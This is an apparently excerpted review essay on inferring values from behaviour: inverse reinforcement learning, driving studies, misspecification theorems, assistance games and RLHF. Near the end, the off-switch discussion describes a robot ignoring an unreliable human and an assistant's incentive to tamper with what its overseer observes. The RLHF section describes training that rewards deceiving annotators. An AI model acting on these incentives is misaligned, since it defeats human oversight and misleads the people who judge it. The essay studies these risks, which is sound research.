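The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations. In one method, they trained a neural network to model the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In a second method, which used no known rewards, they assumed that the agents were close to optimal. They therefore first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

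The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The first two columns are averages calculated from the published results for each kind of agent.

| How the analyst obtained the planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal agents | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming noisily rational agents | 75% | 85% | 80% |
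| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal agents | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The second method earned only 3% without the near-optimal start. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since nothing then prevents the network from learning a perverse planner and reversed rewards.

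Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a neural-network planner outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their table supports this only for agents without noise, where the exact planner did best despite ignoring their biases. For these agents, learning the planner was on average no better than using a network that assumed optimality. With noisy agents, the learned planners did far better than the exact one, which had assumed too little noise. Much of the overall benefit of learning therefore came from handling both kinds of agent. But learning from known rewards also helped considerably with noisy agents that overvalued immediate rewards (about 99%, against 75–77% when assuming noisy rationality).

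A driving simulator could supply known rewards by paying people a fixed amount for each second saved and charging them for each collision. The analyst would have to assume that the payments outweigh everything else the participants care about, such as looking competent, and that people plan the same way for money in a simulator as they do on a road. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks very strong, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

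### When mistakes reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased behaviour can reveal more about a reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, provided that the analyst knows the bias.

In one simulation, a driver in a merging task had one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same merge between two cars. When it planned only three or five steps ahead, a driver with a large weight on speed left the road to pass the car in front, while the others still merged. An analyst who knew the planning horizon could therefore learn something about the weight on speed from drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, but almost nothing from one who planned seven.

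The analyst's average log loss rose with the horizon, from 0.69 for three steps to 0.82 for five and 1.38 for seven. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 44% and 25% for the true reward function, and 25% is no better than guessing among four options.

Randomness in a driver's choices can help an analyst infer the driver's values. If the analyst knows the choice noise, they can use how often the driver picks each option to estimate how much better one is than the other. A driver who always took the better option would reveal only which one it was.

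Chan and colleagues tested eight biases in small random environments. Seven of them revealed more about an agent's values than rational behaviour did, though this compares each bias at its most informative strength with a single rational planner. All the data came from simulations, including one in which a driver left the road to pass a car, which is not typical of real drivers.

The benefit also depends on having the right model of the bias. Treating biased agents as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference and keeping the initial probabilities. Knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, was often enough. An analyst who assumed that short-sighted agents had a fixed horizon, when they actually discounted the future heavily, still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The finding does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the analyst still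 has to get information about the bias from somewhere.

### How much a small error matters

No model of a driver will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates none. The noisily rational and maximum-entropy models still recover how the person ranks all policies if the assumed level of choice noise is wrong, but not if the model has any other error.

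A noisily rational model can describe the driver less accurately if the analyst only wants to know which policy is best. The driver only has to take the best action more often than any other and have some chance of taking every action. Occasional lapses therefore don't change the result, but a driver who usually misjudges gaps between cars can mislead the analyst.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error that misspecification causes in the inferred reward function. They define a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The distance ignores differences in scale and differences due to potential shaping.

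Suppose the analyst uses a behavioural model $f$, which assigns a policy to every reward function, while the driver actually follows another model $g$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\varepsilon$.
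- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can.
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

One of their theorems concerns the discount factor $\gamma$. Let $f_\gamma$ map every reward function to a policy, and suppose that potential shaping with $\gamma$ never changes that policy. Then for any $\gamma_1 \neq \gamma_2$, $f_{\gamma_1}$ is not $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $f_{\gamma_2}$ for any $\varepsilon < 0.5$. This holds for any discount factor used in the distance, and for every transition model in which the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

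The theorem shows that, for all the standard models, using a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar rankings, even when it is arbitrarily close to the true one. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected the rankings to be similar in such cases.

An example shows how this can happen. Take any reward function for a driver behind a lorry. Add 99 to the reward for pulling out, and subtract 100 from the reward for whatever the driver does next. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the changes cancel, because $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$. An analyst who assumes 0.99 therefore cannot tell the altered reward function from the original. If the true discount factor is 0.98, they no longer cancel:

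$$99 - 0.98 \times 100 = 1$$

With choice noise set to one, the altered function multiplies the odds of pulling out by 2.7. Larger additions would make the difference arbitrarily large.

The example also shows that the theorem describes a worst case, because it needs a driver who might enjoy pulling out enormously and hate the next moment almost exactly as much. Restricting the reward function to a few sensible features excludes most such cases. The earlier example had a single weight for a danger five seconds ahead. If the true discount factor per second were 0.87 and the analyst assumed 0.88, the inferred weight would be $(0.87/0.88)^5 \approx 0.94$ times the true one, an error of only 6%. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions can weaken their negative results, but warn that the true reward function must still be among those allowed. The German motorway study failed this condition if,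 as seems likely, its drivers cared about time to collision.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. With two options and choice noise of one, a driver who prefers overtaking by 0.01 units overtakes 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers staying by the same amount overtakes 49.75% of the time, so drivers with opposite preferences behave almost identically. This matters little if the driver is nearly indifferent. But excluding reward functions with small numbers does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without changing the behaviour.

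Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct tiny biases that cause large errors, but these biases affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice. They then prove that

$$\text{expected squared error in the weights} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model}$$

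where $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the weights, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If 73% of drivers pull out and the model predicts 63%, the divergence is about 0.02. With $c = 1$, the weights would then typically be off by at most about 0.2. With $c = 0.01$, the limit rises to about 2.

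The proof requires $c$ to be positive in every situation. This condition isn't met when the data cover only one kind of choice about pulling out from behind a lorry, because many pairs of weights predict the same behaviour. A condition that averaged over varied situations would be easier to meet. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a unique set of weights, but Skalse and Abate point out that this is false in most real cases. However, in simulations and with a bias derived from human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

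The more ordinary mistake of confusing means with ends can also be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies people who judge a situation partly by what it leads to.

In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a learning method produces the worst possible behaviour if it even slightly mixes how useful something is as a means to a goal with the reward itself. A driver, for example, may value the overtaking lane only because it leads past a lorry. A car that learned to value the lane for its own sake might stay there after passing.

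### How far this limits driving research

A few ordinary assumptions rule out the three strange pairs. Almost everyone accepts that drivers want to arrive and do not want to crash, that they usually choose better options over worse ones, and that they plan in much the same way from one junction to the next. The perverse planner contradicts the second assumption because it always takes the worst option. The indifferent planner's reward function assigns no more value to arriving than to crashing, and the perfect planner's assigns value to every action the driver takes for its own sake, so neither describes someone who wants to arrive safely. Researchers may not even need these assumptions to predict traffic, because all the pairs predict the same driving under the conditions observed.

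Ordinary assumptions about drivers, such as that they want to arrive safely and choose sensibly given what they believe, do not settle why someone tailgates. These assumptions hold both for a driver who accepts the risk and for one who underestimates it. The theorem matters in practice here because an assistance system should keep the short gap for the first driver but warn the second.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) confirms that what an analyst can infer about values depends on the strength of the assumptions. It considers someone who is still learning to act well, such as a new driver. If the analyst assumes only that the learner's average losses from mistakes eventually vanish, the analyst can infer the preferred action in each situation but not how much better it is than the others, which is needed to infer a trade-off. Assuming noisy rationality gives a guarantee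 on the whole reward function, with an accuracy that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. But the paper acknowledges that this assumption does not capture people's bounded rationality.

Interventions can reveal some biases that observation alone cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people whose confirmation bias distorts what they learn from experience. It proves that observing their actions may never distinguish them from unbiased people who had different experiences, but that a period in which their choices earn no reward can reveal the bias. The proof assumes a specific model of how beliefs change, which narrows the set of possible planners before the intervention begins.

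The obvious intervention for the tailgater is to explain the true risk. If the driver then leaves a longer gap, most people would conclude that the short one was a mistake. The indifferent planner could still fit both gaps, and a sceptic could say that the explanation had merely frightened the driver. To reject those readings, researchers must assume that people's informed choices reflect their values better than their uninformed ones. This assumption is reasonable for driving, although traffic recordings cannot establish it. Researchers can state it openly and test whether their estimates change without it.

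## Learning values from demonstrations in general AI systems

Most people agree on what a driver broadly wants, but much less on what someone wants when writing an essay, running a household or asking a chatbot for advice. AI systems that learn from these activities have less prior knowledge of people's goals than the driving studies had, and more reward functions fit the behaviour they observe.

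### What open-ended tasks lack

An analyst can specify much of the transition model for driving, because a car's motion follows from the pedals, the steering wheel and the road, but nobody can specify the probability that an apology will end a quarrel. Someone who never apologises may not mind the quarrel or may think apologies don't work. The same ambiguity arose with drivers who underestimate the risk of a crash, but accident statistics at least give the true risk. If the chance that an apology works could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the inferred weight on ending the quarrel can vary tenfold, even if the person's beliefs are accurate.

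Driving studies also look at episodes of a few seconds, so a small error in the discount factor has little effect on the inferred weights. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts John Rust's 1994 result that behaviour does not identify the discount factor without further restrictions. In the earlier example, assuming 0.88 per second instead of 0.87 made the weight on a danger five seconds ahead 6% too low. For a consequence 100 steps ahead, the same error per step would reduce the inferred weight to about a third of its true value.

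People may also change their aims during a long task. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change at every step. In a task with 1,000 possible situations and 100 steps, behaviour leaves 100,000 numbers undetermined for such a reward, compared with 1,000 for a constant one. To choose among the rewards that fit, they look for the one with the fewest changes or the fewest features. They prove that their algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes, but a person's aims may have changed more often than is needed to explain the behaviour.

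Researchers broadly agree that speed, comfort and closeness to other cars matter to drivers, but no such list exists for a good essay or good advice. A neural network can learn the features instead, but this removes the restriction to a few known ones, and that restriction ruled out most forms of potential shaping.

### Whether a learned reward transfers

An engineer could avoid these difficulties by training a system to copy behaviour without inferring any reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats the traditional objection, made by Stuart Russell, that even a slight change in the effects of actions can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies.

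Economists make a similar argument about government policy. Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly varied, so there was no record of how people behave under a low tax. The model of car owners' preferences that Rawat and Rust describe could still forecast that lowering this tax and increasing the petrol tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

This argument is sound for the true reward function, but an estimated one may contain averages that hold only where the analyst collected the data. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard behavioural model can guarantee that the inferred reward will produce the right behaviour after an arbitrary change in the transition model or the discount factor, even if the behavioural model describes the person correctly. The guarantee holds only for a change in the starting point. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered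 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward learned from one environment can transfer to small changes in the transition model, but transfer to arbitrary changes requires data from at least two sufficiently different environments.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, and tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the reward lost in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments all differed to a similar degree in the first column, while in the second some were much alike and others very different.

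| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Behaviour copied from varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward learned from each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned from environments the method selects | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With only one training environment, a learned reward transferred worse than copying the expert. Varying the environments helped far more than the choice between reward learning and copying, at least in the evenly varied set. The expert's behaviour matched the model's assumptions exactly, with a known level of randomness in its choices, which favoured reward learning. But the reward had a separate weight for every state and action, and using a few well-chosen features instead might have made even a single environment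 more informative.

There is a strong argument that copying is good enough when mistakes are frequent and minor, because people can correct the copy when conditions change. In the earlier overtaking example, a car that copied drivers on dry roads would still overtake 62% of the time in the rain, when people do so 17.5% of the time. A few dozen demonstrations in the rain would largely fix this, without anyone needing to know whether drivers dislike crashes or dislike overtaking on wet roads. But with a crash probability of 5% per attempt, the uncorrected car would crash in about three of every 100 encounters with a lorry, against about one for human drivers. The Danish government could not have waited for corrections either, since they would have come only after it had changed the tax.

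### Assistants that remain uncertain

A third approach is to build a machine that treats the reward function as unknown and leaves some decisions to people. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows it. The machine can therefore get more reward by learning what the person wants.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average if the human always decides correctly, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

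The advantage depends on how well people decide. If the human is right with probability $q$, proposing the action is worth

$$0.6 \times 10q - 0.4 \times 10(1-q) = 10q - 4$$

which is less than 2 when $q$ is below 0.6. The robot would then do better by ignoring the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines when deferring remains worthwhile if people can be irrational. People may also lack information, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites work showing that an assistant can then have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

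When the environment changes, uncertainty about the reward function can serve as a warning. Suppose an assistant considers two reward functions, one that assigns +1 and −50 to the outcomes of overtaking and one that assigns 0.49 to the act itself. The two agree on dry roads but disagree in the rain, which gives the assistant a good reason to ask. An assistant that considers only rewards for the act will see no disagreement and carry on overtaking. The approach therefore works only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates.

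*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem than earlier work had. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the computer game Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible designs the person is building. It predicts the design and the person's next actions, then plans with those predictions. With a simulated human, it built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation built 3% and reduced the human's actions to 241. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

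The imitation assistant was at a disadvantage because it learned to help from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, after earlier training on simulated people building alone. The other assistant practised helping in simulation, where the true design was available for training. The test houses were new but the rules of the game were the same, so the study shows that the assistant can handle new goals but did not test it with a changed transition model.

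Assistance games still require a model of how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we cannot infer this model from behaviour alone. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated humans who built nearly optimally predicted real people's actions poorly and finished houses much faster than real people did. Their best simulated human combined planning with imitation of five people.

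### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Knowing exactly what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it will do when its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses whatever it expects to give the best result. The system is "grounded", which means its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the training environment. An observer can see the system's circumstances, its decisions and the results, but does not know what causal model of the world produces its beliefs.

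Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients and treatment 0 helps half of them. Everyone then takes a second drug that brings their blood pressure to this level. The AI may still choose treatment 0, because the training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new level. If it predicts that treatment 0 would help all of that 60% and treatment 1 would help none, its predicted success rates across all patients are $0.2 + 0.6 = 80\%$ for treatment 0 and only 40% for treatment 1.

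For a result that is either good or bad, the advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's own estimation must be at least

$$P_1(z, \text{good}) + P_0(z, \text{bad}) - 1$$

where $P_1(z, \text{good})$ is the share of patients in training who have blood pressure $z$ and do well on treatment 1, and $P_0(z, \text{bad})$ is the share who have it and do badly on treatment 0. In the example this is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$. The corresponding minimum for treatment 0 is −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had already had this level of blood pressure, with the same success rates, the first minimum would be positive and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

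Observing the system in several environments narrows these bounds. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data. The bounds also widen if the AI pursues something slightly different from the result the observer measures. If at least 90% of the patients who do well by the observer's measure also do well by the AI's, the two minimums fall to −0.64 and −0.82.

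These are worst cases, and they allow for strange beliefs about patients. Bellot and colleagues show that some knowledge of the causal structure tightens the bounds. The developers of an automated car, for example, usually know a good deal about how rain affects braking, but they would still have to check that the car's behaviour reflects this.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which ones. In its numerical example, a firm decides whether to enter a market, stay in it or leave. The firm's choices do not separately identify the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value it receives on leaving, so analysts usually assume one of the three is zero.

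The table shows what happens when the government subsidises entry, either by a fixed 0.9 units or by 10% of the entry cost. The two subsidies are equal here because the true entry cost is 9. Before the subsidy, the firm enters a weak market 73.0% of the time.

| Analyst's assumption | Estimated entry cost | Entry with fixed subsidy | Entry with 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true values) | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
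| Scrap value is zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost is zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The fixed subsidy adds a known amount to the difference between entering and staying out, which behaviour identifies, while the percentage subsidy multiplies a cost that it does not. Under one wrong assumption, the estimated cost is negative, so a 10% subsidy acts as a tax and the prediction is less entry.

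The same is true of the driver behind the lorry. A fine for overtaking worth 0.5 units of reward would lower the log-odds of overtaking on dry roads from 0.49 to −0.01. All three reward functions in the earlier example then predict that overtaking on dry roads falls from 62% to 50%, although they disagree completely about rain. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that behaviour can generally be predicted after an option is removed, but generally not after the transition model changes. Restricting the form of the reward can make some of the latter predictions possible, if the restriction is correct.

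Predicting how much better off people will be is harder than predicting what they will do, because it requires further conditions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues therefore calculate ranges for quantities such as average welfare, and these ranges narrow as the analyst adds mild assumptions. The difficulty of predicting welfare is a serious limitation for an AI system that is supposed to benefit people.

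### People who respond to the machine

Even the prediction for a fixed subsidy can fail when several people respond to each other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a subsidy to one firm changes its competitors' behaviour, and that change affects the first firm much as a change in the transition model would.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. They try to infer a reward for the follower that lets the leader choose nearly as well as if the true reward were known, even if the two rewards differ. They prove that watching responses to a single strategy may not achieve even this, however long the leader watches.

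One of their applications is protecting wildlife from poachers. Suppose rangers divide their time equally between a northern and a southern area. One poacher gains 2 from hunting in either area and loses 4 if caught. Another has the same gain and loss in the south, but gains 4 and loses 8 in the north. With a 50% chance of meeting a ranger, hunting in either area has an expected value of 0 for both poachers, so both go north half the time. If the rangers instead spend 75% of their time in the north, the first poacher goes there 12% of the time and the second 5%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from data on the equal patrols, however much they collected.

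Bergerault and colleagues let the leader try strategies chosen to reveal the follower's reward. The guaranteed limit on the leader's loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many. They prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. An automated car could learn more about other drivers by varying how assertively it merges, although experimenting on people in traffic is harder to justify than in a simulation.

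### What other evidence adds

Pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two options they prefer, can cover events that never occur in the recordings. A driver could be asked to choose between staying behind the lorry and overtaking it and crashing. Almost everyone would stay behind, which rules out a reward function that gives overtaking 0.49 whatever the outcome. This answer would not distinguish a crash weight of −50 from one of −149, since both make it practically certain. A question about overtaking with a stated 5% risk of a crash would distinguish them, as the rain did in the earlier example. The analyst still has to assume that people answer such questions the way they drive.

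Choosing the environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping with fewer demonstrations than using whatever data are available. In one test by Villin and colleagues with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. In the chosen mazes, the expert often could not reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. But more demonstrations in the available environments will not help identify a part of the reward that none of them reveals.

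Economists also vary people's options to test whether any reward function fits their choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains a theorem by Sydney Afriat. If someone buys A when B was affordable, and later buys B when A would have cost less, no fixed utility function that always favours having more can explain both choices. If the choices contain no such contradiction, the theorem provides a utility function that fits them. This removes the need to assume a particular form for the reward, but it identifies only a ranking, since any transformation that preserves the order fits equally well. Krishnamurthy also discusses how a radar system could disguise its utility function, and people who know they are being tested might do the same.

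Observing several experts can substitute for observing one expert in several environments, provided the experts want the same things but differ in ability. If a manoeuvre carries a 1% risk of a crash for a skilled driver and 5% for a novice, comparing their choices is like comparing one driver's choices on dry and wet roads. This fails if the novice overestimates their own skill or minds crashing less. A shared reward function is more plausible for two drivers than for two people giving advice.

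Stated reasons help most when a model lacks relevant features or includes irrelevant ones. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations for a robot arm with spoken or written instructions about which parts of the scene matter. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language. A driver who says "I slowed down because of the child" likewise identifies the relevant feature, but not how much delay they would accept for the child's safety. The stated reason may also be wrong.

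Corrections provide evidence about situations that arise only when the machine makes a mistake. When the Minecraft assistant built walls too high, a person removed one block, and the assistant impressed participants by working out the right height and removing the other excess blocks. A missing correction is harder to interpret, because the person may approve of what the assistant did or may not have noticed it.

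### Inferring rewards for language models

Chatbot developers already use comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into preferring unhelpful answers, and that training on those preferences rewards deception.

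Inattention can have a similar effect without any deception. Suppose annotators put a weight of 2 on correctness but notice errors only half the time. When two answers differ only in correctness, they choose the correct one 88% of the time if they notice the error and 50% if they don't, or 69% overall. A reward model that assumes full attention will infer a weight of 0.8. Annotators can see how confident each answer sounds, so the weight on confidence would not shrink in the same way, and the model would learn to trade away too much correctness for confidence. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but pointing out the errors to some of the annotators would reveal the problem.

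*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reconstruct the reward behind a language model's training from preference pairs. It argues that methods which treat all pairs equally inherit the identifiability problem of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Its method uses failures as constraints on the reward, not as noise, and it reports more stable and interpretable reconstructions. These constraints can narrow the set of rewards that explain the training, but the training preferences may contain the annotators' mistakes.

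*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models of human thinking as a further check on learned rewards. Such models could show how much a reward depends on the analyst's assumptions about how people reason.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer rewards from expert demonstrations and write them as code, keeping and revising the versions that work best. In tests on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and Android phone apps, these rewards produced strong policies compared with imitation. A program that rewards overtaking and one that penalises crashes can still fit the same dry-road data, so writing a reward as code does not make it identifiable. But a person reading the code could see which of the two the system had learned and reject the wrong one, which is much harder when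 the reward is a neural network.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training chatbots through assistance games. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by misleading the simulated user, unless it also fooled the judge, and it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. But as in Minecraft, the result would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, who may explain themselves badly, change their minds or accept a wrong answer without checking it.
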